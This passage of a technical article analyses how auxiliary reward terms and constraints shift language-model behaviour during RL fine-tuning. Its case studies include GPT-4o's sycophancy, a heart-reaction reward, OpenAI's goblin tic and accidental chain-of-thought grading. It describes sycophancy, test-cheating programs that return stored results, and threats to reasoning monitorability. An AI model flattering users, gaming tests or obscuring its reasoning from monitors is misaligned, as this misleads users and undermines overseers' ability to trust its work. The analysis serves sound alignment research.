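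Testing the KL result directly would require a stronger penalty and a record of the divergence from the reference policy. With β = 0.1 and a score that π_0 earns half the time, the predicted loss is only 0.003 points at λ = 0.05 and 0.011 at λ = 0.1. If the primary reward is 1 for a correct answer and the model is right 90% of the time, measuring the difference in average reward between two runs to within 0.001 would take about 180,000 answers from each run. Arora and Zanette's MATH500 figures come from 1,500 answers.

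## Fixed penalties, constraints and conditional terms

Measuring a trade-off curve takes many training runs, so developers often choose λ in advance and keep it fixed. The best policy will then give up as much as λ points of the primary objective for one more point of u. Fixing λ does not limit the total loss, which also depends on how many such trades are available.

Suppose λ = 0.2, β = 0.1, and u is 1 for answers that contain a table. If 2% of π_0's answers contain a table, 13% of π_λ's do, and π_λ loses 0.014 points on the primary objective. If half of π_0's answers contain a table, the share rises to 88% and the loss is 0.033 points. With β = 0.01 and a starting share of 2%, practically every answer from π_λ contains a table and the loss is 0.039 points.

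The coefficient is also meaningful only relative to the scale of r. Wu and colleagues point out that multiplying both r and the coefficient by the same constant leaves the best policies unchanged, so a coefficient of 1 is not a neutral choice. With a KL penalty, β must be multiplied by that constant too. A developer who starts scoring correctness out of 100 instead of 1 but leaves λ unchanged makes the auxiliary term a hundred times weaker relative to r.

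### Choosing λ from a limit on the loss

The upper limit derived earlier, λ²U²/(8β), can be solved for λ. To keep the primary loss at or below ε, it is enough that

λ ≤ √(8βε)/U

where U is the range of u. For β = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and U = 1, this gives √0.008, or about 0.089. The simpler limit on the loss, λU, gives λ ≤ ε/U, which is 0.01 here. Either condition is sufficient, so the developer can use whichever allows the larger coefficient. The first does so when ε is below 8β. Without a KL penalty, only the second applies.

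At λ = 0.089, a behaviour that π_0 shows in half of its answers rises to 71%, and the loss is 0.009, close to the permitted 0.01. For a behaviour that starts at 2%, the loss is only 0.0014. With the measured variance of u, the small-λ estimate is too low for this rarer behaviour at larger coefficients, because the variance grows as the behaviour spreads. The estimate would allow a coefficient of 0.32, but the actual loss there would be 0.068, nearly seven times the limit.

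The rule limits the loss in the regularised objective, which is average r minus the KL penalty. Average r can fall further, because the penalty shrinks when the policy moves back towards the reference. Take the earlier example in which β = 0.455 and π_0 gives a good answer, worth r = 1, 90% of the time. If the auxiliary term rewards the bad answer, the rule with ε = 0.01 permits λ = 0.19. The share of good answers then falls to 85.5%, so average r drops by 0.045, while the regularised objective drops by less than 0.005.

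A developer who cares about average r, such as accuracy, needs a stricter rule. By the response formula, average r falls by at most UR/(4β) per unit of λ, where R is the range of r. This bound holds because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and a standard deviation cannot exceed half the range. A λ of at most 4βε/(UR) therefore limits the fall to ε. With β = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and both ranges equal to 1, the limit on λ is 0.004.

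All of these rules with a KL penalty assume that training reaches the policy with the best combined score. If training falls 0.01 short of that score in the first example, Pinsker's inequality allows a primary loss of 0.04. The rules also assume that the KL penalty is implemented correctly, the reference policy is fixed and the coefficient stays at λ. Group normalisation can break the last assumption by cancelling λ.

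### A threshold in place of a coefficient

Instead of choosing λ, a developer can state how much of a score is enough and let training find the coefficient. In the simplest version, the policy maximises r while the average of u stays at or above a floor:

1. Start with λ = 0 and train the policy on r + λu.
2. Measure the average of u over a batch of answers.
3. If the average is below the floor, raise λ in proportion to the shortfall. If it is above, lower λ, but never below zero.
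4. Train on the new total reward and repeat.

The adjustable λ is a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose π_0 shows a behaviour in 2% of its answers, the floor is 10%, β = 0.1, and each adjustment adds half the shortfall to λ. If the policy reaches its optimum between adjustments, λ goes from 0 to 0.04, then 0.075, then 0.104, and settles at 0.17, where the policy shows the behaviour in exactly 10% of its answers. If π_0 had already met the floor, λ would have stayed at zero and the term would have had no effect.

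The final multiplier also measures how quickly the primary objective falls as the floor on average u rises. At a multiplier of 0.17, raising the floor from 10% to 11% would lower the primary objective by about 0.0017. A multiplier that keeps climbing indicates that meeting the floor greatly reduces the primary objective or that the policy cannot reach the floor.

To limit the loss of primary reward r, the floor has to be on r, with the policy maximising the auxiliary reward u subject to it. A floor on u does not limit that loss, because the weight λ on u rises as far as the floor requires.

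Without a KL penalty, the multiplier λ may never settle. In the one-step example from Wu and colleagues, the best policy takes only the rewarded action when λ is below 0.721 and only the preferred one when λ is higher. If the average penalty must not exceed 0.693, half of what the rewarded action incurs, the best permitted policy takes each action half the time. But λ swings around 0.721, so the policy switches between always taking one action and always taking the other. The average penalty over the run meets the limit, but the final policy may exceed it.

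### Composite rewards and Safe RLHF

Two papers from October 2023 applied these methods to language models. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation, using two scores as rewards. One score measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as informing or asking. An average of other measures of quality and variety stood in for human judgement. As training raised either score, this average rose and then fell, the usual sign of over-optimisation.

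The researchers call the score at which quality peaks a proxy point. When they fitted a surface to the results for both scores together, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points measured separately, which they attribute to correlation between the scores. The joint values worked better as thresholds.

Their most successful method kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding both scores at their thresholds. The multiplier on each score could become negative, which penalized the policy when that score rose past its threshold. In five training runs, the method ended with higher quality than fixed weights, even though the researchers had chosen those weights from ten preliminary runs. It also held up better when they trained three times as long.

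Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results, so the method still depends on choosing the threshold well, which requires some access to the true measure of quality. A version that searched for thresholds within a single run also had to query that measure. Moskovitz and colleagues add that convergence guarantees for such methods cover averages over training, not the final policy.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. A cost above zero marks an answer as harmful. Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less, but they could not readily enforce this with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. An average limit of zero would permit one answer with a cost of +9 for every nine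 with a cost of −1.

Over three rounds of training, the share of answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human ratings of helpfulness also rose. The multiplier does not account for all of these changes, since each round also used new preference data and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

A more direct test compared Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier with seven fixed coefficients from 0.01 to 100. Coefficients of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Coefficients of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adaptive multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

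Under a KL penalty, the best policy that meets a limit on average cost is also the best policy for one particular fixed λ, so the adaptive method's advantage cannot come from a better optimum. The method may have found a value of λ that the seven settings missed, perhaps between 2 and 5, or changing λ during training may have made training more effective. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

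### Constrained methods since 2025

Later work has changed how the multiplier moves and what the constraint guarantees. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so a growing multiplier changes the proportions of the two goals without making every update larger. At λ = 9, helpfulness has a tenth of the weight. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), which learns from preference data, reports that its multiplier rose while the cost exceeded the limit and fell afterwards. As expected, a looser limit gave higher helpfulness and lower harmlessness.

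*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. Its method replaces the limit on the average with one that must hold with high confidence. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another successor constrains the whole distribution of costs, because a good average can conceal a few very harmful answers.

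*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) constrains answer length. The developer sets an average token budget B, and an answer of length L has a violation of (L − B)/B if it exceeds the budget and zero otherwise. After each batch, the penalty multiplier rises if the average length is over budget and falls if it is under. The researchers found that without the zero floor, the penalty kept rewarding ever shorter answers and could make training unstable.

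The multiplier is also capped at B/(L_max − B), where B is the token budget and L_max is the longest permitted answer. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens then scores at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is more than the 0 given to a short wrong answer.

The table gives averages over four mathematics tests for two models with 1.5 billion parameters. GRPO here means training on correctness alone.

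| Training | DeepScaleR: accuracy; tokens | DeepSeek-R1-Distill: accuracy; tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1%; 5,176 | 46.7%; 9,940 |
| GRPO | 48.4%; 3,484 | 44.5%; 4,892 |
| Fixed penalty (Arora and Zanette) | 47.2%; 3,277 | 43.6%; 4,382 |
| LACONIC | 50.3%; 2,462 | 44.6%; 2,914 |

Compared with GRPO, LACONIC shortened answers by 29% and 40% in the two models with no loss of accuracy. The fixed penalty saved fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by about a point. GRPO lowered accuracy by more than two points in both models, perhaps because training limited answers to about 4,000 tokens while the tests allowed 32,000.

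*LACONIC* also proves that its idealised procedure ends within B/L_max of the highest reward possible under the budget. For DeepScaleR this is 2,000/4,000, or half the maximum reward, and *LACONIC* calls the bound conservative. The bound also omits any reward lost by imposing the budget, because it compares the result with the best policy that meets the budget rather than with π_0.

Group normalisation causes a further problem for multipliers. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) shows that adding the terms before normalising makes every multiplier affect the shared denominator. Raising the multiplier for one constraint then also changes the relative weight of the reward and of every other constraint. Its method normalises each term separately before applying the multipliers, much as GDPO does.

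Their constraints are rates, such as stepping on lava in at most 1% of episodes in a simple grid world, so the developer can set them without knowing the scale of r. They report steadier multipliers and better adherence to the limits in the grid world, in simulated driving and in mathematics. But they acknowledge that separate normalisation does not exactly preserve the original constrained objective. The multiplier therefore no longer expresses the trade-off in points of r.

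### Floors on the primary reward

The methods so far constrain an auxiliary score. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead sets a floor on performance and shortens answers subject to it. While performance meets the floor, the length budget keeps shrinking. When performance drops below it, the multiplier rises and training gives correctness more weight. This directly limits how much primary performance can fall, provided that the developer knows where to set the floor.

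That number is often unknown. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) faced this problem with exploration bonuses in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. These bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, which helps when the task reward is hard to find but can distract the agent when it is easy to find. They are generally not potential-based, so they can change which policy is best.

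Ideally, the agent would maximise task reward plus bonus while earning as much task reward as the best possible policy. Since that amount is unknown, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO) trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as the standard. EIPO raises the weight on the task reward if the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than the second policy, and lowers it if that policy earns more, which gives the bonus more influence.

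The comparison policy is a running estimate of π_0, so EIPO constrains an estimate of the primary loss itself. To save data, EIPO estimates each policy's results partly from the other's experience, which is reliable only while the two behave similarly. The standard can also be too low if the comparison policy hasn't found the task reward, because almost any policy will then match it.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games with at least five runs per game. Training with a fixed bonus had a 0.49 probability of beating training on the task reward alone, no better than chance, while EIPO had a 0.65 probability. On a subset of games, they tried several values of λ for each game, and none gave a consistent improvement. On games where the bonus helped, EIPO's average was only slightly higher than the best fixed version's, and the difference was well within the uncertainty. EIPO's gains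 were less consistent with a different kind of exploration bonus.

### Conditional and faded terms

A conditional term counts only when the model succeeds at the primary task. The condition can apply to each answer, as when only correct answers earn a brevity bonus, or to the whole run, as in *AALC* (2025). There, the length reward gradually takes effect as validation accuracy approaches a target, so training focuses on accuracy first and length later.

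When a condition applies to single answers, a bonus and a penalty can have opposite effects on accuracy. Suppose π_0 is correct 90% of the time and half of its correct answers are short. With λ = β, a bonus for short correct answers raises accuracy to 94%, because it adds to the reward for being correct. A penalty of the same size on long correct answers creates the same preference for short correct answers over long ones, but lowers accuracy to 86%, because it doesn't apply to wrong answers.

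Some designs combine a condition with a multiplier. *AP-GRPO* (2026), which covers the reconstruction of speech affected by illness, scores how well the output covers the required parts of the speech, and uses that score both as a gate on the reward and as a constraint. The gate still encourages coverage after the speech meets the constraint and the multiplier has fallen to zero.

A faded term starts with a positive coefficient, which the developer lowers during training, often to zero. If the coefficient reached zero and training continued to the optimum, the result would be π_0, because the best policy depends only on the final reward. In the Atari experiments, fading the exploration bonus on a fixed schedule worked better than keeping it constant, but EIPO beat the fixed schedule with a probability of 0.59. In some games the best results came from more exploration late in training, which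 a schedule that only lowers the bonus cannot provide.

The methods differ in what they guarantee and in what they need to know about the primary objective.

| Method | Guarantee | What it assumes about measuring the primary objective |
|---|---|---|
| λ chosen from a loss limit | Best policy loses at most ε | r measures the task |
| Limit on cost or length | Average score within the limit at convergence; no limit on primary loss | r measures the task |
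| Proxy-point thresholds | Convergence of averages, in idealised settings | Some access to the true measure |
| Floor on r | Average r above the floor at convergence | Known, reachable floor; accurate average of r |
| EIPO | Approximately no loss against the comparison policy | Comparison policy is close to π_0 |
| Conditional bonus | A wrong answer never earns the bonus | Correct verdict on every answer |
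| Faded term | Final training reward is r alone | r penalises any unwanted habit that remains |

### When the primary check is wrong

Suppose a model writes programs, and a program earns r = 1 if it passes a set of tests. Among the programs from π_0 that pass, 2% are cheats that recognise the test inputs and return stored results. The cheats are short and the genuine solutions are long, but both earn the same primary reward. Adding a brevity bonus with λ/β = 3 for passing programs raises the cheats' share to 29% without lowering the pass rate.

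Neither a floor on r nor a λ chosen from a loss limit prevents this, because both use the same faulty check. A validation set helps only if it uses different tests. The most readily available remedy is an occasional separate measurement of true quality, which Moskovitz and colleagues rely on.

### When the condition is rarely met

A brevity bonus given only to correct answers acts almost entirely on easy problems, because it can rank answers by length only when a group contains at least two correct ones. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers contains at least one correct answer 0.8% of the time, and at least two about once in 36,000 groups. Because the model uses the same weights for easy and hard problems, the tendency to answer briefly can still spread to hard ones, where correct answers are too rare to counteract it.

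Limits on rare harms have a similar weakness. Suppose the limit is one harmful answer in 10,000 and the multiplier changes after each batch of 1,000. Even when harmful answers occur at exactly the permitted rate, about 90% of batches contain none, so the multiplier drifts down. A batch with one harmful answer then has a measured rate ten times the limit. Averaging over many batches reduces this noise but delays the multiplier's response.

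*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the underlying problem with a small model completing the phrase "This man is a". Standard reinforcement learning quickly reduced the probability of offensive completions but then made little further progress, because the model hardly ever sampled them. The researchers trained a second model to find low-reward completions and lowered their probability directly. The probability of offensive completions then kept falling, with almost no difference in average reward. The method needs about twice as much computation per training step.

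### When a habit outlives its reward

Suppose a bonus has raised a harmless habit from 2% of answers to 75%, and the developer then fades the bonus to zero. If the habit does not affect r and there is no KL penalty, nothing consistently pushes its frequency back down, so it stays near 75% apart from random drift.

With β = 0.001 and the one-number model of training used earlier (η = 1), a KL penalty towards the original reference takes about 1,100 updates to reduce the habit's share to 50% and about 6,500 to reduce it to 10%. If the software had replaced the reference policy while the habit was common, the penalty would preserve the habit instead. If the habit lowers r by 0.01 points, the primary reward alone reduces the share to 10% in about 1,800 updates. Fading therefore removes habits that lower r much more reliably than harmless ones.

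## Tracing a shift to one reward term

Developers usually notice an unwanted habit only after training, then ask what caused it. The habit may come from a reward term, the fine-tuning data or chance. Retraining without the suspected term gives the most convincing evidence. Developers can also rescore stored answers, compare the scores of answers with and without the habit, or track how often the habit appears during training. Each method gives weaker evidence than the one before it, but all three cost far less than retraining.

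### Retraining without the term

If two runs differ in only one reward term, any difference between the trained models comes from that term or from chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a design in which four runs share the same data, number of steps, random seed and hardware. The first run rewards correctness, format and finishing within the token limit. The second adds a reward for answering in the language of the question, and the third instead adds one for obeying an explicit instruction about which language to use. The fourth gives random rewards, so changes that also appear in that run probably do not depend on what the rewards measure.

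Even with a shared seed, the comparison needs repeated runs, because once two policies differ slightly, they write different answers and learn from different samples.

*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) removed reward terms one at a time while training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to reason about scientific texts. Without the term for faithful reasoning, accuracy at detecting claims rose from 84.75% to 99%. Removing either the format term or the attribution term improved every score on the ARIES benchmark but lowered two measures of answer quality on QASA. An ablation therefore measures a term's effect on particular tasks, and that effect can be positive on one task and negative on another. The paper kept the faithfulness term because earlier work suggested that it reduces logical errors, which accuracy scores can miss.

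### Rescoring the same answers

A developer who cannot repeat a training run can take answers stored during training and compute their rewards with and without the term. If the term is a separate number, the developer can subtract it from the total reward. If one grader judges several things at once, the developer has to run it twice, once with the relevant information and once without it.

The comparison should use advantages as well as raw rewards. In the earlier group of eight correct answers, a length term changed the rewards by less than 0.01 but supplied the whole training signal.

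Rescoring shows how the term changed the reward signal on those answers. It does not show what the policy learned from the change or whether that learning spread to other prompts. It also leaves out the answers that a policy trained only on the primary objective would have written.

### Comparing answers with and without the behaviour

A weaker test is to check whether answers that show the behaviour score higher on the term than answers that don't. The two groups may also differ in other ways that explain the gap. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by adding typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model then gave those reviews lower scores, although the first letter should not matter.

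When a language model rewrote each review to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typing errors, so comparing the rewrite with the original still mixed the two changes. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When the model rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of the first letter, which is zero, because both have clean spelling.

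On real reward models, this method found a much smaller preference for long answers than the simple comparison did. The method assumes that unintended edits are equally likely in both directions and affect the score independently of the trait. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The simple comparison can be more useful for predicting a shift, however. The covariance formula implies that a behaviour initially spreads if the policy's answers that show it score higher than its other answers to the same prompt, whatever the reason for the gap. When a term rewards playfulness, as in the earlier example, animals become more common even if deleting them would not change an answer's score. The double rewrite measures whether the scorer responds to the animals themselves. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how this sensitivity affects a trained model's behaviour.

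Under a KL penalty, comparing scores can also predict how much the best policy shifts. A result from Shapira and colleagues implies that, on each prompt, the term multiplies the odds of a behaviour by the average of exp(λu/β) over π_0's answers that show the behaviour, divided by the same average over its other answers. If every answer that agrees with the user gets the same number of extra points, a penalty of that size for agreeing would cancel the rise exactly. This is only a prediction for a real run, because training may stop far from the best policy.

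Inspecting a reward model's internals is not yet a reliable shortcut. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, includes a method that divides a score among the model's internal components. In tests on two production reward models, the components it credited most were not reliably the ones that mattered when researchers intervened on them.

### Tracking the rate over training

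Plotting a behaviour's frequency over training shows when it began to spread. This can rule out causes introduced later, but any reward term active at the time could still be responsible. Small changes may also be sampling noise. Comparing successive releases gives even weaker evidence, because the data, the reward and the users' requests may all have changed between them.

Shapira and colleagues describe the evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy as mostly observational. They too found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its starting model, but that comparison does not separate the reward's effect from the algorithm's.

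### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was one of several changes in the update, which included new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

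In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the shift had probably been amplified by user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers.

It is unknown how much the new thumbs signal contributed. Withdrawing the update reversed all the changes at once, so it could not show which of them mattered, and OpenAI published neither the signal's coefficient nor a run without it. Before the launch, OpenAI also had no deployment tests that tracked sycophancy. Its other offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

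The share of a shift due to each change may not be well defined when several changes act together. Suppose a model flatters users in 2% of its answers and three changes each triple the odds. One change alone raises the rate to 5.8%, which a small trial might miss. All three together raise it to 35.5%. Removing any one of the three lowers the rate by 20 points, so the effects measured in three separate ablations would add up to 60 points, although the total rise was only 33.5. In log-odds, each change contributes a third of the rise. Real changes may interact in more complicated ways, and testing every combination of three changes takes eight runs.

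The thumbs signal could have raised sycophancy by rewarding agreement directly. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because people tend to prefer answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. This conjecture is untested, but it would apply to thumbs clicks, which come from the people who wrote the prompts.

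The other possibility, which is closer to OpenAI's description, is that the new term dilutes r. This happens if the developer rescales the coefficients to add up to 1 or if training normalises the total reward, but not in a plain sum with fixed coefficients. If r and λu are uncorrelated and have equal variance, normalising their sum makes each point of r count 29% less. Even a signal that neither rewards nor penalises flattery could then increase it, because r would correct less of the flattery already present in the starting model.

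### A similar signal at three weights

Meta tested a comparable signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It trained a reward model to predict whether a user would add a heart to a reply. It then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing only the weight on this signal and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

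| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

In the reward model's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, since people often use hearts to close a conversation. The trained models learned to close conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

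The researchers saw no such repetition at a weight of 0.1, but goodbyes had already nearly tripled. Goodbyes, which nobody had meant to reward, rose far more in relative terms than the reactions the signal was supposed to increase.

These figures also allow a rough check of the exponential tilt. At a weight of 0.1, the odds of "bye" were 2.8 times the baseline odds. If the model were at its optimum and every prompt had the same starting rate, tripling the weight to 0.3 would raise the odds to 2.8³, or about 22, times the baseline, and "bye" would appear in 14% of replies. It actually appeared in 2.8%. Neither assumption is realistic, because training may have stopped well short of the optimum and a goodbye suits only some conversations.

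The fall in helpfulness is more surprising, since Han and colleagues generally found that the heart and helpfulness scores were positively correlated. A small weight on hearts should then have raised helpfulness, according to the covariance formula. The researchers attribute the fall to the goals having to share a limited amount of optimisation, which resembles the dilution OpenAI described, but they did not test this explanation separately.

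The 95% confidence interval for the rise in heart reactions runs from about 1% to 19% at a weight of 0.1 and from about 19% to 37% at a weight of 0.3. These intervals cover only random variation in users' reactions, not variation between training runs, because Meta trained only one model at each weight. Each training iteration used 256 H100 processors for one to two days, which helps explain why repeated ablations are rare.

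### Goblins beyond the rewarded context

OpenAI found more evidence about what caused ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, but again had no clean ablation. After GPT-5.1 launched, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. That comparison between releases did not indicate which change in training was responsible.

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.4 and found that responses with the "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The reward may not explain all of this difference, because the personality's instructions asked for playful language and the people who chose it may have asked about different subjects.

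OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of datasets. OpenAI does not report the number of datasets, but the smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with the creature outputs scoring higher in 16. If the reward were equally likely to score either kind of output higher and the datasets were independent, the creature outputs would score higher in at least 16 of 21 datasets 1.3% of the time.

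That probability applies to a signal chosen in advance. If OpenAI screened many signals and picked the one that stood out, chance becomes a more plausible explanation, though the concentration in Nerdy responses had already given reason to suspect personality training. Comparing answers to the same task also removes differences in subject. Together these findings make a good case that the reward favoured creature words, but the percentage shows only the direction of the preference, not its size.

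The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI tracked mentions of the word during training, and they rose by nearly the same relative amount with and without those instructions. This would be expected if training changed weights that both conditions share. Suppose the word appears in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of others, and a shared change triples the odds in both. The rates become about 3% and 0.03%, so the relative rises are almost equal even though the absolute rises differ a hundredfold.

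The formula for the best policy treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change on prompts without the instructions. The parallel rise in both conditions is therefore consistent with transfer between prompts. However, another cause that acted in both conditions, such as a second reward term, would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a run without the Nerdy reward.

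### The fine-tuning loop

A model can also pick up a habit from answers written by an earlier model. OpenAI describes a loop in which a playful style earns a reward, some of the playful answers contain a particular word, and the word becomes more common in the model's outputs. Some of those outputs are then used in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

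Imitation alone would reproduce the word at the rate found in the examples. The growth comes from repeated rewards or from selecting examples that contain the word more often than usual. Suppose a model uses the word in 0.1% of answers and a reward triples this to 0.3%. If the next model imitates those answers and then trains on the same reward, it reaches 0.9%, and a third model trained the same way reaches 2.7%. Without the reused answers, each model would start at 0.1% and end at 0.3%.

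The loop also complicates ablation, the strongest method. Retraining the third model without the reward would give a rate of 0.9%, so two-thirds of the final rate would appear to come from the reward and the rest from the data. But most of that 0.9% came from the same reward, through earlier models' answers in the fine-tuning data. Measuring the reward's whole effect would require removing it from the earlier models too, or replacing their answers in the data.

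OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures then fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Retiring the personality removed the instructions that brought out the habit, but not what the model had learned. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and at the same time filtered creature words from the data, so no one could tell from a fall in mentions how much each measure had contributed.

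The audit also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, so counting only goblins would have understated the shift. Counting every animal would have overstated it, because most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### When a test finds no effect

In a third case, the reward term may have had no effect. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers read the CoT to monitor what a model is doing, and OpenAI did not mean to reward it. In 2026 the company found that some of its graders, language models that score answers during training, had been able to see the CoT. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training samples.

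OpenAI looked for damage in several ways and sent an early draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's methods.

One test rescored the same answers with and without giving the grader the model's reasoning. The two versions of the grader agreed about as often as two versions that were given no reasoning but had slightly different instructions. OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well the reasoning reveals what a model is doing. The score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

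Redwood Research accepts these results but argues that they only set an upper limit on the effect. If changing a grader's instructions altered 3% of its verdicts, an extra 1% caused by the reasoning would be hard to recognise. With simple random variation, distinguishing a disagreement rate of 4% from 3% takes about 2,700 rescored answers in each comparison, and distinguishing 3.1% from 3% takes about 240,000. Two sets of instructions can also differ systematically, so one would have to average over many versions of the instructions as well as rescore more answers.

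Redwood suggests reporting the average difference between the two graders' rewards, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. The spread of that difference would be more informative than its average. If seeing the reasoning led a grader to raise every score by the same amount, the advantages would not change, so the increase would have no effect on the policy's training.

Redwood's next premise is that the monitorability score might miss some important changes. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets behind OpenAI's monitorability tests, with a filter that makes some estimates less sensitive to test cases dominated by noise. Reducing noise helps to detect small changes, but only in what the tests measure.

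Redwood argues that training can be long enough for an effect too small to detect to matter. It estimates that if the reasoning contributes 10⁻⁴ of the reward's standard deviation, training on N samples changes the reasoning about as much as training on 10⁻⁴ × N samples in which the reasoning determines the entire reward. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. If the grader scored 1.5% of them and the reasoning affected 1% of its verdicts, that leaves 1.5 billion affected tokens.

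For an effect confined to 0.1% of the graded answers, the review puts the affected share of the run at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The correct figure is 1.5% × 0.1% = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 150 million tokens. That is still 15,000 answers at 10,000 tokens each. For comparison, Arora and Zanette's length penalties greatly shortened a model's output after training on about 25,600 answers.

### Testing the scaling estimate

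In the earlier one-number model of training, Redwood's rule is exact on average. Each update raises the log-odds of a behaviour by ηλp(1 − p), so the effect of the coefficient and the number of updates depends only on their product. If the steps are small enough, ten million updates at λ = 0.0001 have the same effect as 1,000 at λ = 1. Redwood says it knows of no strong evidence against this linear scaling, which it expects for simple policy gradients with small learning rates.

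However, the rule leaves out noise. The weak term acts over many more samples, and random variation in the rest of the reward accumulates across them. The table compares the total push with the typical noise in a run of a billion answers, of which the affected grader scores 15 million. It assumes that the rest of the reward is unrelated to the feature and has a standard deviation of half a point.

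| Effect of seeing the reasoning | Equivalent full-strength answers | Push divided by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Feature in half of answers changes their score by 0.01 points | 150,000 | 4.7 |
| Feature in half of answers changes their score by 0.001 points | 15,000 | 0.5 |
| Feature in 0.1% of answers changes their score by 1 point | 15,000 | 30 |

So a long training run can accumulate an effect that rescoring would miss, as Redwood argues, but only if the effect is consistent enough. The last two rows have the same number of equivalent answers, but noise would probably hide the effect on the common feature and barely disturb the effect on the rare one. A rare feature has less noise because only the few answers that contain it contribute much to that noise.

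The standard deviation can also exaggerate the push. Suppose half of the answers have some feature. A grader that deducts 0.01 points from each of them pushes as hard on average as one that deducts a full point from a random 1% of them, but the standard deviation of the effect is 0.005 points with the first grader and 0.07 with the second. Redwood's rule is therefore closer to an upper limit when a grader responds erratically.

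The 10⁻⁴ rule does not hold in long runs with a KL penalty. If a feature earns 0.0001 points and β = 0.001, the best policy raises its share from 2% to only 2.2%, however long training continues. A slight disadvantage under the primary reward can also stop the drift. Group normalisation can instead amplify the weak term. If all other rewards tie in 1% of groups, the weak term supplies the whole signal in those groups, and its total influence is about 100 times what the rule predicts. Such ties should be uncommon when graders give fine-grained scores.

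OpenAI's best evidence on the scaling question comes from separate experiments in which it deliberately rewarded properties of the reasoning. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI examined did not change substantially. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for those properties because it tests the effect of many samples directly rather than by extrapolation. Together with the retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, this evidence makes a large general effect unlikely.

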